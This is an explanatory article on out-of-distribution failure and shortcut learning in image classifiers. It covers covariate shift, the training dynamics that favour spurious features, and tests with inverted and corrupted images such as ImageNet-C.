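# Out-of-distribution failure in image classifiers: what distribution shift tests show about the concepts they have learned

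## What a classifier is meant to learn, and how a shifted test checks it

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". The best-known list has 1,000 classes and comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dates from 2009. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers supply labelled examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's labels match the given ones, so nobody writes down the rule that separates cows from camels.

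A network trained this way can label thousands of new photographs correctly but fail when someone inverts the colours, adds noise, turns the object on its side or puts it against another background. Researchers study these failures to infer what rule the network learned. For example, if a network trained to detect cows fails when there is no grass, it may have learned to detect grass instead. How well a failure supports such an inference depends on what people wanted the network to learn and exactly what the test changed.

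### Training, testing and the two parts of a network

Training starts from random parameters. Engineers feed the network images from the training set, which people have already labelled. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the label, and an optimiser changes the parameters to reduce that distance. In the process, the network learns features. A feature is any property of an image that a model can compute and use to predict the label, such as a patch of green, a fur texture or the outline of an ear.

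The trained network has two parts. All the layers but the last turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the representation. The last layer, the readout, multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up a total for each label and returns the label with the highest total. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network with a representation of 128 numbers and a readout that computes two totals, one for "star" and one for "moon". The division matters because a network can compute a feature in its representation but give it almost no weight in its readout. Someone who records only the final label cannot distinguish such a network from one that never computed the feature.

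To check the result, engineers usually split their labelled pictures at random before training and hold one part back. The held-back part serves as an in-distribution test, which uses new images collected from the same source and in the same way as the training images. A good score shows that the network has done more than memorise, but not which rule it follows. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the optimiser finds.

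### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it meets in a test. Write X for the image and Y for its label. A dataset is then a sample from a joint probability distribution P(X, Y), which has two components: P(X), how often each kind of image turns up, and P(Y|X), how probable each label is once the image is given. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution when both components match the training data. Data from a source that differs systematically is out-of-distribution, or OOD. The tests that bear on learned features use one particular kind of difference, covariate shift:

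P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X), while P_train(Y|X) = P_test(Y|X)

In Tamang and colleagues' example, the training pictures show dogs sitting in front of grass. The test picture shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, but the right answer is the same.

New classes are a separate problem. If a classifier whose only labels are "dog" and "cat" receives a picture of a fox, neither label is correct. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines this case, semantic shift, as having no overlap between the training and test labels. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that under covariate shift researchers measure whether the model still gives the right label, whereas with new classes the model should make no prediction. For example, a food classifier should reject a selfie. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the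 two as independent axes, with an unknown bicycle as a case of new classes and familiar objects at night as a case of covariate shift. Both are called OOD, so readers easily confuse them. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, separated four meanings of the term and warned that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. What follows concerns only covariate shift.

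The condition on P(Y|X) applies to the whole image, so the link between the label and one part of the image can change even when the condition holds. Suppose that most dogs in the training set sit on grass and most dogs in the test set do not. The correct label for each image is the same as before, but the probability of "dog" given grass has fallen. The link between grass and "dog" was a spurious correlation because it held in the training data but not in the task more generally.

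Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) observe in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that one can compare P(Y|X) between two datasets only on inputs that occur in both. A training set of ordinary photographs contains no colour-inverted dogs, so it provides no evidence about how to label one. Researchers who say that inversion keeps the label are therefore relying on their own judgement of what the picture still shows.

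### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort the decision rules a network might implement into four nested sets. The largest contains all possible rules, most of them useless. The second contains the rules that fit the training set. Some of these overfit, meaning they label the training images correctly but mislabel new images from the same source. The third set excludes the overfitting rules, leaving those that also pass the in-distribution test. The fourth contains the intended rules, which also label OOD images correctly because they rely on intended features, the features that the people who set the task want the network to use.

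A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but isn't one the classifier was meant to learn. It relies on a feature that predicts the label on in-distribution images but not under a shift that people want the task to cover. A larger in-distribution test doesn't help to find shortcuts, because the shortcut and the intended rule both give correct answers on those images.

The same paper illustrates this with a toy experiment. Each image is a 200-by-200-pixel canvas with one white shape on it. The training set has 2,000 stars, all in the top right or bottom left quarter, and 2,000 moons, all in the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars. A classifier could therefore separate the training images by at least three features: location, number of white pixels, or shape. People asked to sort the images use shape.

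Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. Its accuracy was 100% on the training images but fell to 51.0% on a test set of 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons placed anywhere on the canvas.

The network was almost certainly not guessing, even though a coin toss would score about the same. About half of the randomly placed shapes land in quarters that match their training positions, where the network should nearly always be right. If it guessed on the rest, it would score about 75% overall. Its score of 51% means that it got nearly all of the rest wrong, as a location rule would, labelling stars as moons because they appeared where moons had appeared in training.

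They also trained a convolutional network on the same images. It slides the same small filters over the whole picture and then averages each filter's response over all positions, which discards most of the information about where the shape was. This network scored 100% on both the training images and the relocated ones. The training data were identical, so the difference in results came from the network's design. The data are therefore only part of the reason training so often ends in a shortcut.

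The convolutional network's 100% score does not show that it had learned shape. Moving a star does not change its number of white pixels, so a rule that counts pixels would also have scored 100%. Geirhos and colleagues point out that randomising the size of the shapes would expose such a rule. The table shows how each rule should perform. In the last column, the shapes vary in size but stay in their training quarters.

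| Rule | Training images | In-distribution test | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise the training images | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

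### From a drop in accuracy to a feature

Nearly all tests of this kind rest on one inference. If a change to the images preserves both the correct label and the information needed to identify it, then a drop in accuracy shows that the model's decisions depended on something the change disturbed.

Let s(x) be the intended feature of image x, such as the object's shape, and let t be an alteration that preserves it, such as moving the object, so that s(t(x)) = s(x). If the model's output f(x) depends only on the shape, then f(x) = h(s(x)) for some function h, and f(t(x)) = h(s(t(x))) = h(s(x)) = f(x). The model would then give every altered image the same label as the original, so its accuracy could not change. If accuracy does change, the output depends on something besides the shape.

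Four things must hold for this to go through:

- The change must preserve the label. Turn a handwritten 6 upside down and it becomes a 9, so a network that answers "9" has made no mistake.
- The information must survive as well. Under heavy enough blur the picture still comes from a photograph of a dog, but nothing in the pixels shows it any more, and every observer fails.
- The shift must be new to the model. A network that trained on thousands of noisy pictures can pass a noise test because noise was in-distribution for it. This is hard to establish for web-scale models, which train on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web.
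- There must be a defined right answer. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training on natural images and testing on white noise, which is certainly a shift but has no solution.

Their conditions for a good OOD test overlap with this list. They ask for a well-defined intended solution and a clear distribution shift, which one can check by training a second classifier to separate the old images from the new. They add that most current models should struggle with the test. This last condition helps researchers decide where to spend limited effort, but the logic of the test doesn't depend on it. A benchmark that most models failed in 2020 also stops meeting this condition once most models pass it.

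Even when all four conditions hold, the "something the change disturbed" need not be a shortcut. The proof above assumes that the network reads the shape perfectly, but a real network estimates it, and the change can make that estimate wrong. If a network finds outlines by looking for sharp edges, for example, random noise adds false edges everywhere and accuracy drops, although outline was the right feature to use. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which deals with detectors of faked voices, makes the same distinction. A shift in recording conditions degrades almost any model, so the loss alone does not mean that the model learned the wrong features. To count as a shortcut, the suspect cue must go with the label in training, the model must use it, and performance must suffer when the link between cue and label changes. A general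 decline under noise does not meet that standard, but the star and moon experiment does, because its errors occur where location and shape disagree.

Cai and colleagues worked out how to divide a drop between different causes. Let P be the training distribution, Q the test distribution and S a distribution over the inputs that are common in both. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected error on input x under the training and the test labels. Then the increase in error is a sum of three terms:

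E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term grows when the test has more of the examples that were already hard in training. The middle term measures a change in the relation between input and label, and the last term measures failure on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Their running example is a model that predicts employment from census data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy might be lower in Maryland because it has more of the kinds of people who were already hard to predict, because similar people there have different odds of having a job, or because it has kinds of people who were rare in the training data.

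Image tests can have the same ambiguity, because a new set of photographs may contain more pictures that are hard to classify. Altered copies of the original test images reduce this ambiguity because both sets show the same animals.

A classifier can pass a shifted test by using a shortcut that still works after the shift, so a pass needs to be interpreted as carefully as a failure. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found a realistic case. They searched for small sets of spatial frequencies (coarse or fine patterns of light and dark) that were enough on their own for a network to recognise an ImageNet class. The sets contained about 5% of the frequencies in a picture and mostly corresponded to textures. Networks that relied on them could still score well on OOD tests that leave texture largely intact, but this reliance hurt their performance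 on cartoons, paintings and sketches.

### Who decides what is intended

This all assumes that one feature is the intended one, but nothing in the training data marks it as such. Location and shape predict the star and moon labels equally well. *Shortcuts*, a magazine version of the argument that three of the paper's authors published in The Gradient the same year, calls this their most important insight: both features are valid solutions given the training setup, so there is no reason to expect a network to prefer shape.

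Formal definitions still leave people to choose which features a classifier should use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task. Its example is a classifier for landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is a spurious cue if the aim is to sort the birds by their bodies, but if the aim is to sort them by habitat, the background is relevant and the shape of the feet is spurious. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. It proposes calling a feature a shortcut only relative to another feature, judged by the model's errors on images where the two conflict.

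Bell and Wang coded 287 machine-learning papers by the reasons each gave for calling a correlation spurious, allowing more than one reason per paper. In 126 papers, a reason was that the correlation does not generalise to new data, and in 104, that it is irrelevant to the task. Another 80 appealed to harm and 53 to what a person would use. Only 12 relied on causation, which is how statistics defines "spurious". Bell and Wang note that no correlation holds under every possible distribution, and that researchers rarely say which distributions they have in mind, so even generalisation is less objective a reason than it sounds. A failed test therefore shows a mismatch between the network's rule and somebody's purpose. This mismatch can matter a great deal, for instance in a hospital, but one could not find it by inspecting the network and its data alone.

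"Failure to generalise" is therefore an imprecise description. The fully connected network generalised its location rule very well, applying it to stars in positions where no star had appeared in training and labelling them "moon". Geirhos and colleagues cite larger examples, such as networks that label abstract striped patterns "guitar" with high confidence, and describe such cases as a failure to generalise in the intended direction.

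People are prone to miss this because they assume that success at a familiar task means doing it in the familiar way. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to run a maze by distinguishing fine shades of colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the apparent ability vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour. For more than a century, comparative psychology has had a rule against this error, Morgan's Canon, which comes from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's advice not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapt the rule to machine learning, arguing that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains its score.

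The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a network has such abilities, but the paper that proposes it says explicitly that networks may still be able to acquire them. The shortcut must also be an adequate explanation, and it no longer is if it fails to predict the model's results on a new test. The paper recommends running a baseline that has no access to the intended feature. For example, if a network that uses only small local patches of each photograph does surprisingly well on a benchmark, a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that any other network uses the shape of the whole object.

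## Why training settles on shortcut features

When two features fit the training labels equally well, as location and shape did for the stars and moons, the optimiser and the design of the network determine which one the network learns. Nearly all optimisers are forms of gradient descent. At each step they calculate how a slight change to each weight would alter the loss, then move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the first few steps, the network can come to depend much more on one feature than the other for reasons that have little to do with how reliable that feature is.

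### A worked example with two features

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reduced the problem to two numbers per image. In a version of their task with example values filled in, the label y is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. The intended feature, the animal's shape, always agrees with the label, so x₁ = y. The shortcut feature, the background, is larger but less reliable, with x₂ = 5y on 95% of the images and −5y on the other 5%.

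The model has two weights. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The logistic loss on one image is

log(1 + exp(−y × score))

which is high when the score has the wrong sign and close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. Under this loss, each image pulls the weights by y times its features, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is near 1 for badly mislabelled images and near 0 for images that the model already gets right by a wide margin. At zero weights it is ½ for every image, so the average pulls are:

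- intended: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- shortcut: ½ × 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.25

After one step the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 2.25. The score multiplies each weight by its feature, so the contributions are in the ratio 0.5 to 11.25, or 1 to 22.5. The shortcut's size counts twice, once in the gradient and once in the score, while its unreliability reduces its contribution by only 10%. The model is now right on 95% of the images and wrong on every image where the two features conflict.

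If training continues with a step size of 0.1, the contributions develop like this:

| Steps | Intended feature's contribution | Shortcut's contribution | Conflicting images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.1 | all wrong |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.5 | all wrong |
| about 240 | 1.8 | 1.8 | on the point of turning right |
| over 50 million | 14.7 | 1.5 | all right |

By the tenth step, the gradient on the intended weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.1. The model now classifies most images correctly by a fair margin, so they hardly affect the gradient. Each conflicting image still affects it strongly, but these images are only 5% of the data.

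Long training does repair this model, but very slowly. To get every image right by a margin of at least 1, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 5w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 5w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the minimum-norm solution is (1, 0), which uses only the intended feature. Gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the direction of this solution. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that after t units of training, the shortcut's contribution relative to the intended feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In the example, the shortcut's contribution levels off near 1.5, and the intended feature's contribution slowly outgrows it. Soon after step 240, the model would still mislabel a test image with a background twice as strong as any in training if the two features conflict.

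### Memorising the exceptions

In the two-number model, only the intended feature can correct errors on the conflicting images. A large enough network can also correct them using incidental details unique to each photograph, such as a particular arrangement of leaves.

Suppose the example has 1,000 training images, 50 of them conflicting, and each image also has a private detail of size 20 with its own weight. In the minimum-norm solution, the intended feature now contributes 0.34 and the shortcut 0.59, and the private details supply the rest, so all 1,000 training images get the right label. A new image has no learned private-detail weight to correct its score, so every new conflicting image scores 0.34 − 0.59 = −0.25, which has the wrong sign. Further training only brings the weights closer to this solution.

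Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found the same pattern in photographs. They trained networks of increasing width to tell blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond men are rare, and gave each combination of hair colour and gender equal total weight in the loss. The narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the combination it handled worst) of 74.4%. The widest networks fitted every training image and had higher average accuracy on new images, but their worst-group accuracy was below 40%. On Waterbirds, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds, the best small model had a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, while models large enough to fit every training image reached at most 57.6%. In a simulation, the harm from size disappeared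 when the researchers removed the shortcut or made the groups equally large, so size alone was not the cause.

The worked example also unrealistically assumes that a weight of 1 on the intended feature is enough for any number of images. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the norm of the smallest weights that separate handwritten digits by the intended features alone, and found that it grows with the number of images. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases. The total norm can then be smaller if the model uses the shortcut for most images and the intended features only to fit the few that conflict with it. Let r be the norm needed to fit the conflicting images through the intended features, divided by the norm needed to fit all the images that way. For a shortcut of size 1, the minimum-norm solution gives it a weight of at least 1 − 2√r, which is 0.6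 when r is 0.04. Flipping the background then lowers an image's margin by twice the shortcut's weight, or at least 1.2, so the model mislabels an image it had classified correctly by a margin of 1.

They call this problem a geometric skew and the slow correction in the two-number example a statistical skew. To isolate the statistical skew, they built a training set with equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting images, then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. The copies add no new points to separate, so the minimum-norm solution stays the same, but neural networks trained on the set with copies still relied more on the shortcut.

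### Simple features and starved features

In the worked example, both features are equally simple because one threshold on either number separates the classes. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied features that differ in simplicity. They define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature.

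In one test, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the photographs did not change their predictions, but randomising the digits reduced performance to chance. The networks ignored the photographs even though these were learnable, as one of the networks scored 95.4% on the photographs alone. In a synthetic version of the test, networks relied on a single simple feature instead of 249 complex ones, each of which was fully predictive.

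The preference for simple features can lower accuracy even on in-distribution data. Shah and colleagues built datasets that combined a simple feature that allows at most 95% accuracy with complex features that each allow 100%. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100%, but with the simple feature present they stopped at about 95%, even after a search over step sizes, batch sizes and other settings. Combining several networks did not help on these datasets, because each relied on the same simple feature.

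The results are stark partly because the datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work used such data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. It is much harder to say how many straight pieces "cow shape" needs in ordinary photographs.

Simplicity describes which feature gets ahead. Gradient starvation is an account of why the others stay behind, and the drop from 0.5 to 0.1 in the worked example is a small case of it. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features slowed the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature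 i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

Making one feature stronger reduces how much the trained network uses the other. This has been proved for two coupled features of unequal strength in very wide networks whose output is approximately linear in their parameters.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate gradient starvation with points in a plane, in two classes that only a curved line can separate. A network with 500 hidden units learned the curve. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, opening a gap just wide enough for a straight line, and the network learned to separate the classes by horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation failed to make it learn the curve again. The researchers add that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is still reliable at test time, because it keeps the network from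 fitting weaker features that are only noise.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of a feature that are also set independently in the worked example. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label, which is 95% for the background above. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature. They varied availability by multiplying the feature's size or by passing it through layers of random computation. They then compared how much each trained model relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically optimal classifier would.

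When the intended feature was 90% predictive and the shortcut was 85% predictive but 64 times larger, networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it. This is compatible with the strong bias in the worked example, which is also linear, because that bias occurs early in training, whereas Hermann and colleagues tested models after training. They also proved, for an approximation of a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), that if two features are equally predictive, the network is biased towards the more available one.

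One thing that makes a feature more available in an image is the area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard network on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. This could explain why classifiers so often rely on the background instead of the animal. On Waterbirds, accuracy on images where the bird and background conflict rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. Because they changed availability directly, these results are better evidence about cause than a correlation across datasets would be.

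Availability and predictivity are harder to separate when measured in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with the shortcut's correlation with the label.

### A formal measure of shortcut bias

Comparing these accounts requires a measure of how far a model relies on a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, from May 2026, proposes one based on pairs of images. Let A and B be two features. Take all pairs that differ in A but share B, and let S_A be the share of them to which the model gives the same label, minus the share whose true labels are the same. Define S_B in the same way on pairs that share A but differ in B. Feature A is a shortcut relative to B if S_A < S_B, and

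shortcut bias = (S_B − S_A) / 2

In the worked example, let A be the background and B the shape. After ten steps, the model labels images by background alone. Two cows on different backgrounds get different labels, so S_A = 0 − 1 = −1. A cow and a camel on the same background get the same label, so S_B = 1 − 0 = 1. The shortcut bias is 1, its maximum. Once the model labels every image correctly, both terms and the bias are 0.

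The paper also proves that any classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has some shortcut relative to the intended feature. The proof uses the classifier's own output as the shortcut feature, so its definition of a shortcut is broad enough to cover every error, including those caused by blur or bad luck.

Another current definition of a spurious feature would exclude the background in the worked example. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that, during training but not in deployment, carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. In the worked example, shape always predicts the label correctly, so the background adds no information, although the model relies on it almost completely for the first training steps.

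### Where the accounts conflict

Researchers disagree about whether a shortcut has to be simpler than the intended feature. Simplicity bias can explain a shortcut only if the two features differ in complexity, but Nagarajan and colleagues produced failures even when the intended feature fully predicted the label, a linear boundary on it was enough, and the shortcut was only partly predictive. Simplicity is therefore one reason training can favor a feature, and the feature's size and the difficulty of fitting rare images are others.

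Two papers conflict more sharply over mini-batches, the small random samples of images from which most training computes each step. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* models each image as a player in a game who chooses whether to push the network towards the shortcut or the intended feature. Under its assumptions, using the full dataset for each step leads in the long run to the shortcut, while using mini-batches leads to the intended feature. A month later, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that mini-batch training learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and then suppresses the intended feature. In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither is informative alone, and the shortcut is a third input that usually gives the label directly.

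Much of the difference comes from the papers' assumptions. The game theory paper assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a two-layer network from its random starting weights. But their proof holds only if the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. They have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the intended feature, in units separate from those that keep the shortcut.

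The experiments do not settle whether mini-batches protect against shortcuts either. The game theory paper used handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. Accuracy on in-distribution images was 98.06% with mini-batches and 97.10% with the full dataset, but this gap is small and was measured on images where colour usually matches the label. The paper also reports that smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias itself, which is more direct evidence. However, Shah and colleagues also trained with mini-batches, and their networks still relied entirely on the simplest feature, so mini-batches offer at best partial protection.

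### What more data and larger models would change

More images from the same source will contain the same correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing near water, from those that data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature on only the waterbird pictures. Collecting images more broadly can remove the correlation with the signature, but the correlation with water will remain. A shortcut can also be useful when the intended feature is noisy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can improve in-distribution performance.

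More data can still help by making memorisation harder. In the worked example with private details, using ten times as many images in the same mix raises the number of exceptions to memorise from 50 to 500. The minimum-norm contributions change to 0.83 for the intended feature and 0.16 for the shortcut, so new conflicting images get the right label. If the private details also grow, from size 20 to about 63, the original failure returns. The outcome in this model depends on the number of conflicting images relative to the network's capacity to memorise them.

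The other accounts suggest that more data would help less. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough images to learn the complex features perfectly but still did not use those features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network fails with a number of examples that would be enough without the shortcut. On both accounts, adding images where the features conflict should help more than adding images in general. Sagawa and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy by discarding most of the majority-group images, leaving less than 5% of the data.

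Whether larger models rely more on shortcuts depends on the training set. Hermann and colleagues found that depth increases the bias toward shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues found that width also increases it when the shortcut is more informative than the intended feature and few training images have a shortcut that conflicts with the label. In their simulation, when matching and conflicting examples were equally common, larger models were more accurate on whichever group they classified worse.

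## Inverted, corrupted and rotated images

People can usually recognise a dog in a photograph that has been inverted in brightness, made grainy or turned upside down. Each change keeps the label but makes the pixels very different from those in an ordinary training set, so researchers tested these shifts early on. Neural networks of the 2010s did badly on all three. Experiments that then added altered images to the training set are more informative about what the networks had learned, because they show whether the benefit extends to new classes, other kinds of noise or other objects of the same class.

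### Brightness inversion

Inversion replaces each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with 1 − x. Colour images have their red, green and blue values inverted separately, so a red sign turns cyan, but every edge stays where it was. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained small convolutional networks on ordinary images and tested them on both ordinary and inverted ones. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10), and 43 types of German traffic sign.

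| Images and observer | Ordinary images | Negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, network | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| Digits, network trained with shifted and mirrored copies | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| Photographs, shallowest network | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| Photographs, deepest network | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| Traffic signs, network | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| Traffic signs, ten people | 98.48% | 97.31% |

Guessing would score about 10% on the digits and photographs and 3.76% on the signs. The ten people could see an example of each sign and did not know that some of the images were negatives. Their scores show that, at least for the signs, inversion preserved the label and the information needed to identify it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that this may not be true of ImageNet, which has many closely related classes.

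As with added noise, a network that relies on outlines can still fail on negatives. The simplest edge filter subtracts the left pixel from the right one and outputs zero if the result is negative. Where black (0) is to the left of white (1), it outputs 1 − 0 = 1. On the negative, the same edge gives 0 − 1 = −1, so the filter outputs zero. A filter with the opposite weights would respond there, but the later layers may have learned to use only the first filter. The drop in accuracy therefore shows only that the networks' answers depended on the direction of contrast or on colour.

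Hosseini and colleagues attribute the better results on photographs to the variety of colours within each class. The training set has birds of many colours, so a rule tied to one colour would fail even on ordinary birds. Signs of one type nearly all look alike, so training does not penalise a rule tied to their usual colours. Converting the signs to greyscale did not help (12.29% on negatives), so the network depended on light and dark as well as hue. The explanation fits the results, but the datasets differ in other ways, such as the number of classes.

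The result for shifted and mirrored digits is more surprising. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is a standard way to make networks generalise better. Here it left accuracy on ordinary digits unchanged and reduced accuracy on negatives almost to chance, and the researchers got the same result each time they repeated the experiment. All the added copies had light strokes on a dark background, so they did not teach the network to ignore brightness. Hosseini and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the training distribution that an ordinary test cannot detect. This explains the lack of improvement better than it explains the harm. Perhaps the network relied more on the brightness of the strokes because it was among the few things that stayed constant once their position varied more, but the experiment did not test this.

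### Learning to ignore inversion

A model is invariant to a change if its output stays the same when the change is applied. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network can learn this as a general rule. They trained a network on ordinary images of all ten digits and negatives of nine, then tested it on negatives of the tenth, repeating this with each digit left out in turn. Accuracy on the left-out negatives averaged 97.7%, compared with 28.3% on negatives for a network of the same design trained only on ordinary digits. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the same procedure raised accuracy from 38.7% to 75.8%. The network had already seen the ordinary versions of the left-out negatives in training, which probably made the test somewhat easier.

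When 9 was the omitted digit, the network had no inverted 9s to train on, so it could not have memorised what one looks like. It must have learned features from the other digits that are much the same in both versions, and applied them to the 9. In pictures of the network's second layer, the outputs for an ordinary 9 and an inverted 9 looked alike, which is consistent with this. The original failure therefore arose because ordinary training did not require the networks to learn the invariance, not because of a fixed limit of convolutional networks.

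However, they do not always learn it, even when training encourages it. The 97.7% result required batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard mean and spread for each mini-batch. Without it, accuracy on the omitted digit was 0%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network was probably using a new shortcut. In training, light backgrounds appeared with the other nine digits but never with the omitted one, so a light background reliably ruled out that label.

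The researchers also trained one network to label both digits and letters, but included negatives only of the letters. With 10 to 100 inverted letters, accuracy on inverted digits fell from 28.3% to 0%, possibly because the network had learned a similar shortcut, that a light background means a letter. With 10,000 ordinary letters and their negatives, accuracy on inverted digits rose to 99%. Replacing the letters with images of random pixels and their negatives gave no benefit, so the network needed images with some structure to learn from.

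Hosseini and colleagues also trained three networks of the same design that all scored 99.5% on ordinary digits but differed on negatives. The first, trained only on ordinary digits, scored 28.3% on negatives, and the second, trained on both kinds, scored 99.5%. For the third, they labelled each negative as the next digit, so that a negative of a 3 counted as a "4". It scored 0% on negatives when marked by the true digits and 99.5% when marked by the shifted labels. It must therefore have identified the shape of nearly every negative, and its 0% score came entirely from how it turned shape and brightness into a label.

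### Corrupted images

Corruptions are general degradations such as noise and blur, as opposed to changes that someone has designed to fool a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built what became a common test of them, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
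- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. The mildest are barely noticeable, and the strongest can make the picture nearly unrecognizable. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions but allow training on other distortions.

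Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The network's corruption error is

CE(c) = [sum of E(s, c) over the five severities] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Here is an example for fog with invented error rates:

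| Network | No fog | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum over fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New network | 24% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 78% | 86% | 320 |
| AlexNet | 44% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 95% | 400 |

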